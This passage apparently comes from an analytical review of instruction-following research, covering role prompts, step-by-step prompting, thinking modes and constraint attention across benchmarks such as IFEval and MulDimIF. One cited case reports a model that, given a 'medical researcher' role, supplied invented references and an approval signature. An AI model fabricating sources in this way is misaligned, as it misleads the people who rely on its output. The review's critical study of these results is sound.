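An average loss of 26 points from a few added words is surprisingly large, and the test's design might account for some of it. If the rewriting garbled a constraint in some of the prompts with roles, every model would fail those prompts, and all the scores would fall by a similar proportion. The results roughly fit this pattern. Six of the eight models kept between 66% and 68% of their original score, although they come from three developers and vary greatly in size. GPT-5.4 kept 74% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept 77%.

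Faulty prompts are probably not the main cause. The researchers added identical constraint sentences to both versions and removed pairs in which a constraint clashed with the task. Garbled prompts should also have affected titles as much as keywords, but titles were affected less. The losses may be similar because professional roles conflict with the same constraints in every model. A third version of each request, with an equally long phrase that assigns no role, would show whether the effect comes from the role or from any extra wording.

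The models may also have become less likely to follow the constraints over several turns, but the later turns probably did not count towards the compliance scores. A simulated user extended each request into a conversation of up to five exchanges, and the two versions of a conversation could develop differently after the first reply. The eight models produced about 2,680 conversations each, with an average of 1.54 constraints per conversation, or roughly 33,000 constraints in total. This matches the number of checks in the regression, so it seems that the checker tested each constraint once per conversation. The adjustment for the length of the first reply suggests that the checker tested that reply.

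The choice of tasks is a more serious concern. All the requests came from users who had chosen to assign a role, and the main analysis kept only tasks that the paper classes as medium- or high-discrimination. If those labels mean that a role noticeably changed the answers, the sample over-represents large effects, and the loss on an average request would be smaller.

Some passes without a role may also have been refusals. In another of the published cases, a user asked for a medical case study without commas. With no role, the model refused, and the published parts of its refusal contain no commas, so a checker could pass it. As a "medical researcher", the same model wrote a detailed case study and later supplied invented references and an approval signature. In such cases, the role makes the model attempt a harder task. The paper doesn't report how often models refused, but refusals are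 unlikely to account for much of a 26-point drop.

*Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) independently tested seven models in the roles of eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000 and Queen Catherine. The models took IFBench, scored with its official script, at ten points in conversations of over 100 exchanges. At most of these points, they were less accurate with a character than without one. The paper reports that models without a role were already better at following instructions at the first point, which had no conversation before it, so a role can do harm even in a single exchange. The gap was smaller in larger models but significant even in Gemini 2.5 Flash.

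This is stronger evidence for the direction of Ji and colleagues' result than for its size. The role text in *Persistent Personas?* included instructions to elaborate where appropriate and never leave character, which may have caused some of the harm. A user who writes only "You are a cardiologist" gives neither instruction.

### Expert roles and judges' ratings

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion about format. They tested 12 roles on six models, most with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and found that expert roles helped models follow the format, tone and intent of a request but lowered their factual accuracy. They suggest that models learn facts in their initial training on large amounts of text, and learn to follow formats and adopt a tone in later training on instructions. In their account,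 a role resembles the later training material, so it strengthens those habits and interferes with the recall of facts. If this were right, roles should raise compliance.

The evidence on format comes from MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions in eight categories. A judge model rated each answer from 1 to 10. With a long expert role, the average rating rose by 0.65 for extracting information from a text, 0.60 for science questions and 0.40 for reasoning, but fell by 0.65 for coding. Each category has only ten questions, so a single answer going from 2 to 8.5 could raise the average by 0.65.

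The results for other models are also less favourable than the paper's summary suggests. Hu and colleagues compared five models with and without a role matched to each category.

| Average MT-Bench rating | Without role | With matched expert role |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.23 | 7.46 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 6.51 | 6.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.56 | 7.53 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 6.78 | 6.73 |
| Mistral-7B | 8.74 | 7.16 |

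Expert roles brought no general improvement, even in a judge's ratings. Two models improved slightly, two hardly changed, and Mistral-7B got worse in all eight categories.

The loss of factual accuracy is clearer. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of knowledge, accuracy fell from 71.6% without a role to 68.0% with a minimal role such as "You are a mathematician", and to 66.3% with a description of about 150 tokens, though longer descriptions also produced the largest gains in ratings. Some of the lost accuracy may come from how models select an answer rather than from what they know. Llama-3.1-8B dropped from 77.3% to 21.8% on social science questions when its role was a helpful assistant. Random guessing among four options gives 25%, so the role probably disrupted how the model chose a letter.

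Hu and colleagues did not test whether longer roles also reduce compliance with output constraints. Ji and colleagues' examples show that even a short role can cause a failure, since "analyst" was enough to bring four commas into the reply about salaries.

The two studies' results conflict less than they seem to, because a judge's rating and a strict checker measure different things. The MT-Bench judge based its ratings on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth and clarity. One of Hu and colleagues' examples is an email asking a supervisor for feedback on a report. The version written without a role is two plain sentences totalling 25 words, and the judge gave it 7. The version written with a writer's role has a subject line, a polite opening and a numbered list, and it got 9. If the user had asked for at most 30 words, a strict checker would have passed the first email and failed the second.

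Judges can also reward elaboration that makes an answer worse. In another part of the study, Mistral-7B scored its own answers to mathematical questions and preferred the one it had written in the role of a mathematician in 68 of 100 comparisons. When a separate judge rated Mistral's answers to the mathematical questions in MT-Bench, the same role lowered the average score from 9.05 to 6.10. Hu and colleagues conclude that the model had rewarded long, step-by-step presentation instead of correct mathematics. They then changed this step to show the model both answers together, in both orders.

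Ji and colleagues measured compliance with the checker, so the loss of compliance doesn't depend on a judge. They told the judge to ignore word counts, required keywords and similar rules. Its scores for expert depth agreed well with those of three human annotators, but they depend on the length of the reply and the choice of judge. Among Qwen replies, the gain in depth fell from 0.97 points to 0.46 when only replies of similar length were compared. On a common set of 200 pairs, the gain was 0.35 with a Qwen judge and 0.05 with Claude Opus 4.8.

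*When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) also used a judge. Across 1,140 questions and 38 expert roles, it found only small overall differences in quality but substantial changes in the character of the answers. The results were best for advice on subjects such as medicine and psychology.

### Combined instructions and irrelevant details

A role that seems harmless by itself may cause problems when combined with other instructions. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues, 2026) tested five OpenAI models on 164 programming problems under 27 prompts. The prompts combined three levels of role (none, a developer, a senior Python developer with 15 years of experience), three output formats (free, JSON, XML) and three levels of urgency. The team measured the effect of each addition separately, then compared the sum of these effects with the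 result for the full combination.

When a prompt combined JSON output, a role and urgency, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini solved 3 to 12 percentage points fewer problems than expected from the separate effects. The largest shortfall, 12.2 points, occurred in GPT-4o-mini with JSON, the senior developer role and moderate urgency. The two GPT-4.1 models, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions more closely, did not show this pattern. These results measure whether the code worked, not whether the JSON was valid. They also don't show that the role was responsible, because the shortfall includes any conflict between JSON and urgency. But they do show that testing the role alone can miss a problem that appears in the full prompt.

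Users often add personal details to a role, such as a name or a biography. *Principled Personas* tested details irrelevant to the task by giving nine models one of 12 names or one of six favourite colours, then having them answer questions on 27 tasks in knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. For each task, it compared the worst name or colour with no role. The difference was significant in 14% to 59% of tasks, depending on the model and the detail, and accuracy fell by almost 30 points in the worst case.

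Taking the worst of 12 names exaggerates the problem, because some name will do badly by chance even if names have no effect. But a regression that included all the names and colours also found a significant average drop. Relevant expertise was safer, helping or making no significant difference in 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant attributes helped only the two with at least 70 billion parameters and tended to make smaller models worse.

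All these tasks have a correct answer and none has an output constraint, so the study can't show that a name makes a model miss a word count. It still gives the teacher a reason to leave out details the story doesn't need, such as a name, a home town or a favourite colour. The teacher could also drop the role and ask directly for what it was meant to produce, such as short sentences and common words. A tutor role may still help with the vocabulary level, and running the same requests with and without it would show whether it makes the model miss the word count more often.

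## Step-by-step prompting

Planning the length of each sentence ought to make it easier for a model to meet the teacher's word count. This expectation comes from mathematics and logic, where researchers found around 2022 that models solved far more problems when they wrote out the intermediate steps.

Writing down the steps of a calculation helps because each step needs the result of the previous one. Most output constraints don't work that way. A ban on commas, for example, needs no calculation and is easy to understand, but it is hard to obey in every sentence until the reply ends. The teacher's word count involves some arithmetic but also depends on every sentence.

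### The same models with and without reasoning

The main evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who also used their plain and step-by-step prompts as baselines for their test of few-shot examples. They ran every model twice on the prompts in IFEval and ComplexBench, once with only the request and once with added instructions to think step by step about the constraints, write this reasoning after the label THINK, and put the answer after the label ANSWER. The models ran at temperature 0, so they always chose the most likely next token. The scores are the share of constraints met, with loose scoring on IFEval.

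| Model | IFEval, plain | IFEval, step by step | ComplexBench, plain | ComplexBench, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.6% | 90.2% | 69.8% | 67.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5% | 79.5% | 67.5% | 66.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.6% | 77.3% | 66.8% | 60.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.2% | 84.3% | 71.2% | 71.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.2% | 59.0% | 55.8% | 54.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 70.4% | 61.9% | 50.0% | 45.7% |
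| Mixtral 8x7B | 53.0% | 56.4% | 60.4% | 58.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 49.0% | 40.7% | 36.0% | 26.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35.9% | 31.6% | 44.1% | 38.8% |

Step-by-step prompting lowered the IFEval scores of 12 of the 13 models in the paper's main table. Only Mixtral 8x7B improved, and the mean score across all 13 fell by 5.6 points. The paper reports that every model's score also fell on ComplexBench.

The paper's counts of models don't agree, though the differences don't change the direction of the result. The text says that 13 of 14 models scored lower on IFEval, while the table lists 13 models, 12 of which scored lower. The missing model may be GPT-4o-mini, which the text mentions but the table omits. The abstract gives the total as 15, perhaps because it includes two reasoning-trained models from a separate comparison, and the conference version of the abstract gives it as "20+".

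The losses vary greatly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 0.4 points, or about three of IFEval's 834 constraints, whereas Llama 3 8B missed about 135 more constraints than before. The two models with the smallest losses are among the strongest, but stronger models did not always lose less. Llama 3.1 70B lost 8.3 points, as did the much smaller Llama 3.2 1B.

This prompt might help because it tells the model to think about the constraints as well as the task. But it also adds a requirement, the two labels, and gives the model more text to produce. The experiment therefore measures the effect of the whole prompt, which may differ from the effect of reasoning alone.

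In an independent study, *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models*, Tencent's UTU Team (2025) also found that step-by-step prompts lowered accuracy. Across four models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, prompt-level accuracy on IFEval was 3 to 17 points lower than with plain prompts. The team blames shallow reasoning, in which the model briefly paraphrases the request instead of working out how to meet it. On ComplexBench, Qwen2.5-7B wrote only 80 tokens of reasoning on average.

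Longer reasoning did not help much in Li and colleagues' experiment, though. The correlation between reasoning length and change in score ranged from −0.18 to 0.15 across models and benchmarks, with no consistent direction. A model can paraphrase at length without reasoning deeply, so this result doesn't rule out the UTU Team's explanation.

### Four patterns in the replies

To find out what had gone wrong, Li and colleagues examined all 541 IFEval prompts and over 1,000 ComplexBench samples by hand. Most of the changes fell into four patterns. The paper gives an example of each, comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, so the examples illustrate the patterns but don't show exactly what a step-by-step prompt does.

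Reasoning sometimes helped with structure. One prompt asked for the name of a new fashion company in double angle brackets and told the model to repeat the request first. The model left out the repetition when it answered directly but included it when it reasoned first. Li and colleagues compare the reasoning to a checklist that kept the model from overlooking anything. However, the printed reasoning mentions the brackets but not the repetition, so it isn't clear that the reasoning made the difference.

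Step-by-step reasoning also helped with unusual demands on wording, such as using the letter q six times. In the printed example, a cover letter had to end with an exact phrase containing a phone number. The reply without reasoning failed because it added a full stop after the phrase. With reasoning, the model wrote that the number had to be the last text in the letter and left out the full stop. This example is more convincing because the relevant rule appears in the reasoning and the answer follows it.

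Models followed simple rules less often when their reasoning focused on planning the content. They exceeded word limits, used capitals in text that had to be lowercase, or kept writing after a required closing phrase. The printed example is the hotel advertisement without commas, in which the model also had to repeat the request before answering. The reply with reasoning mistakenly copied the instruction to repeat the request as well, and that sentence contains a comma. The advertisement itself has none. The error looks like a copying mistake, so the example illustrates the pattern poorly, even if the pattern is common.

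Models also added material nobody had requested, such as an explanation, a translation or a comment after a quotation. In one example, the model had to write a haiku in Italian about a yacht, with at least four n's and no commas. The haiku met all three constraints, but the checker recorded a failure because the reasoning before it contained commas.

The paper doesn't report how many cases fall into each pattern, so it's unclear which kind of failure causes most of the loss. The harmful patterns are more relevant to the teacher. A model that plans a plot, a setting and a moral may write a story too rich to fit in 100 words, or add a note explaining how it chose the vocabulary.

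### Constraint attention

Li and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the models. Before a language model writes a token, it gives every earlier token a weight, known as attention, that determines how strongly that token influences the next one. These weights add up to 1. If the tokens that state a constraint get very little attention while the model writes its answer, the model may fail to apply the constraint, so the team measured how much attention those tokens received.

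1. GPT-4o picks out the parts of the prompt that state constraints. The tokens in these parts form a set, *C*.
2. The model answers the request twice, once directly and once after reasoning.
3. For each token *t* of the answer, the constraint attention is the average weight on the tokens in *C*:

   α(t) = (1 / |C|) × Σ aⱼ(t), summed over every token j in C

   Here aⱼ(t) is the attention that token j receives when the model writes token t, averaged over the model's attention heads (parallel units that each compute their own weights), and |C| is the number of tokens in *C*.
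4. Averaging α(t) over all the tokens of the answer gives one value, β, for each run. The attention drop is the difference between the runs:

   Δβ = β(direct) − β(after reasoning)

The calculation gives a separate Δβ for each layer of the model. A positive Δβ means the constraints received less attention after reasoning. Suppose the constraints take up 20 tokens and receive 10% of all attention in the direct run but 6% after reasoning. Then β is 0.005 in the direct run (0.10 ÷ 20) and 0.003 after reasoning, so Δβ is 0.002. The calculation includes only attention during the answer, not during the reasoning.

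Δβ was positive in most cases, meaning that attention to the constraints dropped. The drop was larger on average when reasoning had lowered compliance than when it had raised it, particularly in the early and middle layers. When reasoning helped, attention to the constraints often rose as the model began its answer. The paper presents these measurements for two very small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. It is unknown whether larger models behave the same way, and outsiders can't measure attention in closed models such as Claude.

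### Whether lost attention causes the failures

Constraint attention drops partly because the attention weights add up to 1, so extra text leaves less for each token. If a model spreads its attention evenly over 250 tokens, each gets 0.4%. After 80 more tokens of reasoning, each gets about 0.3%. Constraint attention has then fallen by about a quarter, even though constraint tokens still get the same weight as all the others. One would therefore expect a positive Δβ in most cases even if reasoning did no harm.

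This arithmetic doesn't explain why the drop was larger in the failures. Longer reasoning seems unlikely to be the cause, because the correlation between reasoning length and compliance was close to zero in the two models with attention measurements. Answer length is a more plausible cause. The UTU Team reports that a step-by-step prompt increased Qwen2.5-7B's average answer on ComplexBench from 332 to 419 tokens. A longer answer spreads attention more thinly and gives the model more chances to break a rule, so it could lower both attention and compliance without either causing the other.

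The correlation could arise even if lost attention doesn't cause the failure. The reasoning often restates the constraints, and a model can draw on that copy while it writes the answer, but the measure counts only attention to the original prompt. The failure might also come first and lower attention. Once a reply has begun an explanation that nobody requested, the constraints have less bearing on the next word, so attention to them may fall. β averages over the whole answer, including everything after the mistake. Measuring attention only up to the first violation would show whether the drop precedes it.

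Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, found an association in the opposite direction. They took problems a model had solved, added constraints its correct solution already met, and had the model solve the problems again. Many models then failed some of the problems. In mathematics, models gave more attention to the constraints in failed answers than in successful ones, and the gap grew towards the end of the answer.

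Their measure differs from that of Li and colleagues. At each token, it takes the smallest group of earlier tokens that together receive half of the attention, and calculates what share of this group belongs to the constraints. It then divides by the constraints' share of the whole text to correct for the effect of extra text, and it uses only the last four layers. More importantly, they count a reply as a failure when its solution is wrong, not when it breaks a constraint. Both results could hold if attention to the constraints reduces attention to the problem. But the results show that high attention to the constraints is not a reliable sign of a good reply.

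Changing the attention directly is a better test of cause than correlating it with failure. In *Spotlight Your Instructions*, Venkateswaran and Contractor (2025) raised the attention on chosen parts of a prompt whenever it fell below a 10% target. If the constraints receive 5%, their method doubles the constraints' weights and then rescales all the weights to add up to 1, which leaves the constraints with about 9.5%. Prompt-level accuracy on IFEval rose by 5 to 11 points in all seven models they tested. Llama 3.1 8B went from 42% to 51%.

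This is good evidence that attention affects compliance, but the starting scores were unusually low. Qwen2.5-72B scored 49% without the method, compared with 87.6% on the same measure in the UTU Team's tests. Venkateswaran and Contractor used a model to rewrite the IFEval prompts so that the constraints were separate from the task, and some of the gain may offset damage from that rewriting.

More attention to the instruction isn't always better. In one example, an extreme attention target made the output incoherent. Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, argue from a mathematical model that too strong a boost suppresses the details of the user's request. Their method, which adds a fixed amount to the instruction's attention scores, matched or beat the alternatives on 15 tasks, mostly with Llama 3 8B. Those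 tasks concern matters such as emotion and truthfulness rather than word counts or commas.

None of these interventions used step-by-step prompts. An experiment that did could let a model reason, then raise attention back to its level in the direct run while the model writes the answer. If compliance recovered, lost attention would be a likely cause of the decline. Otherwise, the drop in attention would probably be a side effect.

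### Reasoning left in the scored text

As with the prompts that contained examples, extraction errors may account for some of the loss. If a model omitted or changed the ANSWER label, the extraction program may have sent the reasoning to the checker along with the answer. Loose scoring allows an extra line at the start or end, but not several paragraphs. The reasoning itself seldom obeys the constraints. According to *ReasonIF* (2025), reasoning traces complied less often than final answers for each of the six constraint types tested, and no model ever wrote its trace in valid JSON or entirely in capitals.

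The Italian haiku shows how this could happen. Li and colleagues state that they scored the model's answer, yet the haiku failed because of commas in its reasoning. The same reply passed the check for Italian, even though several paragraphs of English should have made it fail, so it's unclear what text the checker received. The printed example also comes from thinking mode, so we can't tell from it how often the problem affected step-by-step replies.

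The scores with the plain prompt also suggest a technical problem. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model trained to write out its reasoning, met only 30.9% of IFEval's constraints in this study. The UTU Team measured 71.8% for the same model, and Qi and colleagues measured 71.6%. Leaked reasoning could explain the gap, because this model reasons even without being asked. It can't explain the result for Qwen2.5-7B, which answers directly by default and scored 63.6%, against 80.6% in Qi and colleagues' tests. A low limit on reply length might explain both gaps, and would have harmed the step-by-step replies most, since they are longer.

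One condition in the UTU Team's experiments partly tests for leakage. The model wrote its reasoning in one call. In a second call, it received the original request and this reasoning, with an instruction to respond directly, so the scored reply should contain only the answer. The table gives prompt-level accuracy on IFEval with loose scoring.

| Model | Plain prompt | Reasoning and answer in one reply | Reasoning and answer in separate calls |
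|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.3% | 28.7% | 42.0% |
| Ministral-8B | 59.5% | 48.8% | 58.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.8% | 69.5% | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.6% | 79.9% | 81.2% |

Separate calls recovered 80% of the loss in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 91% in Ministral-8B, so the harm in these two models came mostly from putting the reasoning and the answer in the same reply. Qwen2.5-72B recovered only about a sixth of its loss, so combining them is unlikely to be the main problem there. Qwen2.5-7B did even worse on IFEval with separate calls, although they raised its ComplexBench score from 74.5% with a plain prompt to 76.5%. Perhaps the wording around the request in the second call interfered with IFEval constraints such as repeating the request exactly.

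In the UTU Team's results on IFBench, Ministral-8B's prompt-level score with a plain prompt was 16.7% under strict scoring and 23.1% under loose scoring. With a step-by-step prompt, the strict score fell to 15.3% but the loose score rose to 29.6%. Nearly half of the replies that passed under loose scoring therefore needed an edit, such as removing the first or last line. With separate calls, the gap between the two scores shrank to about 5 points. This pattern suggests that many of the step-by-step answers met their constraints but included a stray line or some formatting. The gap did not widen in this way for Qwen2.5-7B, so the problem depends on the model.

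However, separate calls change more than the text that gets scored. The model also gets the request a second time and no longer has to produce labels, and either change could improve compliance. Separate calls are still a sensible precaution for the teacher, who can ask for the plan in one message and the finished story in the next. The plan then can't add to the story's word count, though a faulty plan can still spoil the story.

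*When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026), a follow-up on thinking mode, tested five Qwen3 models on IFEval with thinking on and off, removing the reasoning before checking the answers. With thinking on, prompt-level accuracy under strict scoring fell by only 0.6 to 3.5 points. For constraints on exact form, such as a ban on commas, the loss was 8.5 points overall but only about 2 points among pairs of answers of similar length, which supports the idea that longer answers cause much of the loss. Because these models were trained to reason, we can't tell from their smaller losses how much of the decline in Li and colleagues' models was due to leakage.

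Researchers could resolve much of this uncertainty by using the saved replies from the original experiment. Counting the step-by-step replies that lack an ANSWER label, and rescoring the others on the answer alone, would separate the extraction program's errors from the models' errors.

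## Built-in thinking modes

In thinking mode, a model reasons without being prompted to, and software removes the reasoning before anyone checks the answer. A step-by-step prompt adds instructions about how to reason and where to put the answer, which the model may fail to follow.

Many models let users switch thinking on and off, so researchers can test its effect fairly cleanly. The software for Alibaba's Qwen3 models adds an empty reasoning block after the user's request when thinking is off, to signal that the model should answer without writing out its reasoning, and omits the block when thinking is on. The request and the model's weights (its learned parameters) stay the same. Comparing a reasoning-trained model with an ordinary one is less clean, because any difference in results may come from other parts of their training.

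According to *Path-Lock Expert* (2026), models with both modes still leak reasoning when thinking is off, so the off setting acts like a weaker form of thinking. Comparing the two settings could therefore understate the effect of thinking. The leaked text also goes to the checker, which could make the off setting look worse than it is. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) uses a finer scale of six settings, one of which turns thinking off but adds "Think step by step" to the prompt. This allows a direct comparison of the prompt and the built-in mode in the same model.

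### Thinking on and off in nine models

Senthil Kumar ran five Qwen3 models and four of Tencent's Hunyuan models on IFEval's 541 prompts with thinking on and off. The models always output the most likely next token, and the checker received only the final answer. The table gives prompt-level accuracy with strict scoring. The last two columns show the share of prompts whose result changed when thinking was turned on.

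| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on | Change in points | Fail to pass | Pass to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 62.5% | 59.0% | −3.52 | 8.3% | 11.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 73.0% | 70.6% | −2.40 | 5.5% | 7.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.1% | 73.8% | −1.30 | 5.2% | 6.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 76.5% | 76.0% | −0.55 | 4.8% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.2% | 73.9% | −2.22 | 4.6% | 6.8% |
| Hunyuan-1.8B | 48.1% | 49.7% | +1.66 | 13.1% | 11.3% |
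| Hunyuan-4B | 61.4% | 64.7% | +3.33 | 12.6% | 9.1% |
| Hunyuan-7B | 63.4% | 63.4% | 0.00 | 11.8% | 11.6% |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 71.0% | 72.5% | +1.48 | 10.4% | 8.5% |

All five Qwen3 models did slightly worse with thinking on, while three of the four Hunyuan models did slightly better. More individual results changed than these averages show. In Qwen3-14B, 26 prompts changed result for the better and 29 for the worse, a net loss of three. When Senthil Kumar repeated the Qwen3 runs with other random seeds, every model still did worse with thinking on, but the size of the loss varied by up to 0.55 points, as much as the 14B model's entire loss.

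Depending on the model, 10% to 24% of prompts switched between pass and fail. Almost any small change to the input would make some borderline prompts switch, so this rate alone doesn't prove that thinking matters. Looking at which constraints improved and which got worse is more informative.

### Counting and exact form

Senthil Kumar sorted IFEval's 25 constraint types into three groups.

| Group | Change in Qwen3 | Constraint types |
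|---|---|---|
| Planning (5 types) | +5.3 points | number of words; frequency of a letter; minimum number of highlighted sections; number of placeholders; number of paragraphs, one with a given first word |
| Precision (9 types) | −8.5 points | all capitals; all lowercase; no commas; quotation marks around the reply; exact closing phrase; repeating the request; two separate responses; a postscript; reply in a given language |
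| Neutral (11 types) | +0.6 points | required, forbidden or repeated keywords; number of sentences, paragraphs or bullet points; JSON; a title; and three others |

The planning constraints require the model to count or coordinate across the whole reply, which it can do in a trace. The precision constraints depend on exact local form, so one stray comma or capital letter can break them. In the teacher's request, the word count is in the planning group, and "bridge" and "lantern" are in the neutral group. Thinking should therefore help more with the length than with the required words.

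However, Senthil Kumar formed the groups after seeing the Qwen3 results. A constraint type went into the precision group because thinking had consistently lowered its score, so the group's average change was bound to be negative. The group names are an interpretation, and some constraint types don't fit it well. For example, counting sentences or bullet points also takes planning, and JSON also requires exact form, but thinking had no consistent effect on these types.

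The Hunyuan results are a fairer test because he applied the same groups to these models without changing them. Compliance with planning constraints rose in all four models, by 10.6 to 20.1 points, and compliance with precision constraints fell in all four, by 5.3 to 9.6 points. The two families moved in opposite directions overall because their losses on precision constraints were similar, but Hunyuan gained roughly three times as much on planning constraints. Both families answered the same prompts, though, so the split between planning and precision could still partly reflect how IFEval's constraints are worded.

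Longer answers seem to account for much of the loss in precision. Thinking added 11 to 67 words to the average Qwen3 answer, but the median changed by at most 16 words, so a minority of answers must have grown considerably. Among pairs of answers whose lengths differed by no more than 30%, the precision loss was 1.6 points instead of 8.5. A 10% limit gave a loss of 2.3 points but left only 24% of the pairs. The planning gain stayed between 3.6 and 4.7 points at every length limit.

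Comparing only answers of similar length may also exclude some of the failures that need explaining. If a model adds a comment after a required closing phrase, the comment both breaks the constraint and lengthens the answer. Leaving out such pairs reduces the measured loss but doesn't show that length caused the failures, so the penalty unrelated to length could be larger than 2 points.

### Reasoning about a constraint and still breaking it

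To test whether Qwen3 complies more often when its reasoning trace discusses the constraint, Senthil Kumar split each trace into overlapping passages and used a small search model to score each passage's relevance to the constraint. The highest passage score was used as the score for the whole trace. In a check on 50 traces, the real constraint scored higher than a randomly chosen one 49 times, so the scores do depend on the specific constraint.

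A reasoning trace's relevance to the constraint hardly predicted compliance. The correlation was about 0.15 for neutral constraints, 0.02 for planning and −0.05 for precision, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. For planning constraints, the most relevant traces came from the 39 cases in which the model failed with thinking on but passed with it off. A search model can detect that a passage mentions a rule, but not whether the plan is good. The result also depends on the measure, since a simpler measure of similarity between trace and constraint gave a correlation of +0.21 for precision constraints.

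In two of the published failures, the model gave a count that met the constraint but was wrong. Qwen3-1.7B had to write two poems with at least 300 words in total. It planned 150 words for each poem in its trace and ended its answer with a note giving the word count as 300, but the checker found 247. Qwen3-4B had to write a rubric in which the letter i appeared fewer than six times. It reported five in its answer, but the checker counted 69.

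Senthil Kumar calls both cases an execution gap: the model understood the rule but didn't carry it out. This fits the poems, but in the rubric the reasoning was already wrong, because the trace listed an i in "to" and none in "Effective communication". Such mistakes are common because models process tokens, which usually contain several letters. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) asked eight open models how many characters a given string contained. With thinking off, accuracy on English words fell from 97.7% for one-token words to 46.2% for words of six or more tokens. With thinking on, it fell from 100% to 75%. Not every model ran in both modes, so the difference between the modes isn't purely an effect of thinking.

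The teacher should count the words with a program and ignore any word count in the model's reply. Including a count also makes the reply longer.

Senthil Kumar's other test, activation patching, was meant to show where in the model the two modes diverge. It covered each constraint that one mode met and the other missed. Before writing anything, a model reads the whole prompt and computes internal values, called activations, for every token at every layer.

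1. Save the activations from reading the prompt in the mode that passed.
2. Run the mode that failed, but replace the activations of one component in one layer with the saved ones.
3. Let the model write a complete new answer and check the constraint again.

Across four Qwen3 sizes, this patching repaired 32% to 58% of precision failures and 14% to 40% of planning failures. Senthil Kumar suggests that the model often has the information it needs for precision constraints once it has read the prompt, whereas some of the planning gains depend on the trace. He also warns that the comparison is asymmetrical, because the planning failures happened with thinking off and the precision failures with thinking on, so the patches went in opposite directions.

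A more serious problem is that the patches should have replaced the activations with practically identical ones. In Qwen3, a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. The two prompts are identical until the off version adds its empty reasoning block, and the patches cover only the positions that both prompts share. The repairs probably came from tiny numerical differences between runs, which can change one word and then everything after it.

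This would explain why it hardly mattered which component he patched. In the 4B model, patching any of the three kinds of component repaired 40.0% of the planning failures. It would also explain the higher repair rate for precision, because those runs include a long trace in which a small difference can grow. If so, the test is weak evidence of where the modes diverge, and many of the switches between pass and fail were unstable to begin with.

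### Requests with several constraints

Thinking looks much more useful in MulDimIF, the benchmark in which Ye and colleagues also compared ways of stating constraints. They ran three of the same Qwen3 models on the same 1,200 items with thinking on and off, and checked only the final answers. With thinking on, prompt-level accuracy rose from 56.2% to 61.0% in the 8B model, from 60.0% to 64.4% in the 14B model and from 58.9% to 66.5% in the 32B model. All three had done slightly worse on IFEval with thinking on.

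The number of constraints may explain much of this conflict. IFEval prompts have about 1.5 constraints on average, while MulDimIF's have up to eight. The table shows how many points scores changed when thinking was on.

| Test | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | −1.3 | −0.6 | −2.2 |
| MulDimIF, one type of constraint | −0.7 | −2.0 | +1.3 |
| MulDimIF, two types | +8.0 | +5.7 | +7.0 |
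| MulDimIF, three types | +7.0 | +8.0 | +10.0 |
| MulDimIF, four types | +5.0 | +7.0 | +12.0 |

Thinking made little difference on either benchmark when prompts had a single type of constraint, but it raised all three models' scores by at least 5 points when prompts had two or more types. A reasoning trace may help a model keep track of several requirements. Splitting the IFEval results by the number of constraints in each prompt would be an easy way to test this.

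Ye and colleagues observe that thinking mostly helped where the models had been weak. Scores on length constraints rose by 2.7 to 6.5 points, while scores on content constraints, which were 84% to 88% without thinking, changed by less than 2. Stronger categories have less room to improve, which could explain some of this pattern. There are also exceptions, such as the 14B model, which already did best on prompts with examples and gained another 7.5 points on them.

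The gain in length agrees with Senthil Kumar's results for his planning group, but the gain in the language category contradicts his results for the precision group. The language category, which covers the language of the reply and rules such as capitalizing every word, improved by 4.7, 2.6 and 12.0 points in the three models. Senthil Kumar found that thinking made Qwen3 worse at keeping to a required language or using only capitals. In Piao and colleagues' audio tests, which also included capitals and JSON, Gemini 2.5 Flash followed the format rule more often with thinking on. Thinking therefore doesn't always harm exact form, and its effect seems to depend on the model and on what else the prompt asks for.

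The teacher's request combines a length, a vocabulary level and two required words, so it resembles the harder MulDimIF items more than a typical IFEval prompt. This is a reason to leave thinking on.

### Comparing reasoning-trained models with ordinary ones

Several other studies compare pairs of models. Li and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and compared DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1, a related model trained to reason. The scores are the share of constraints met.

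| Pair | Benchmark | Ordinary version | Reasoning version | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on | IFEval | 90.6% | 90.2% | −0.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on | ComplexBench | 69.8% | 69.0% | −0.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | IFEval | 85.2% | 83.3% | −1.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | ComplexBench | 71.2% | 71.1% | −0.1 |

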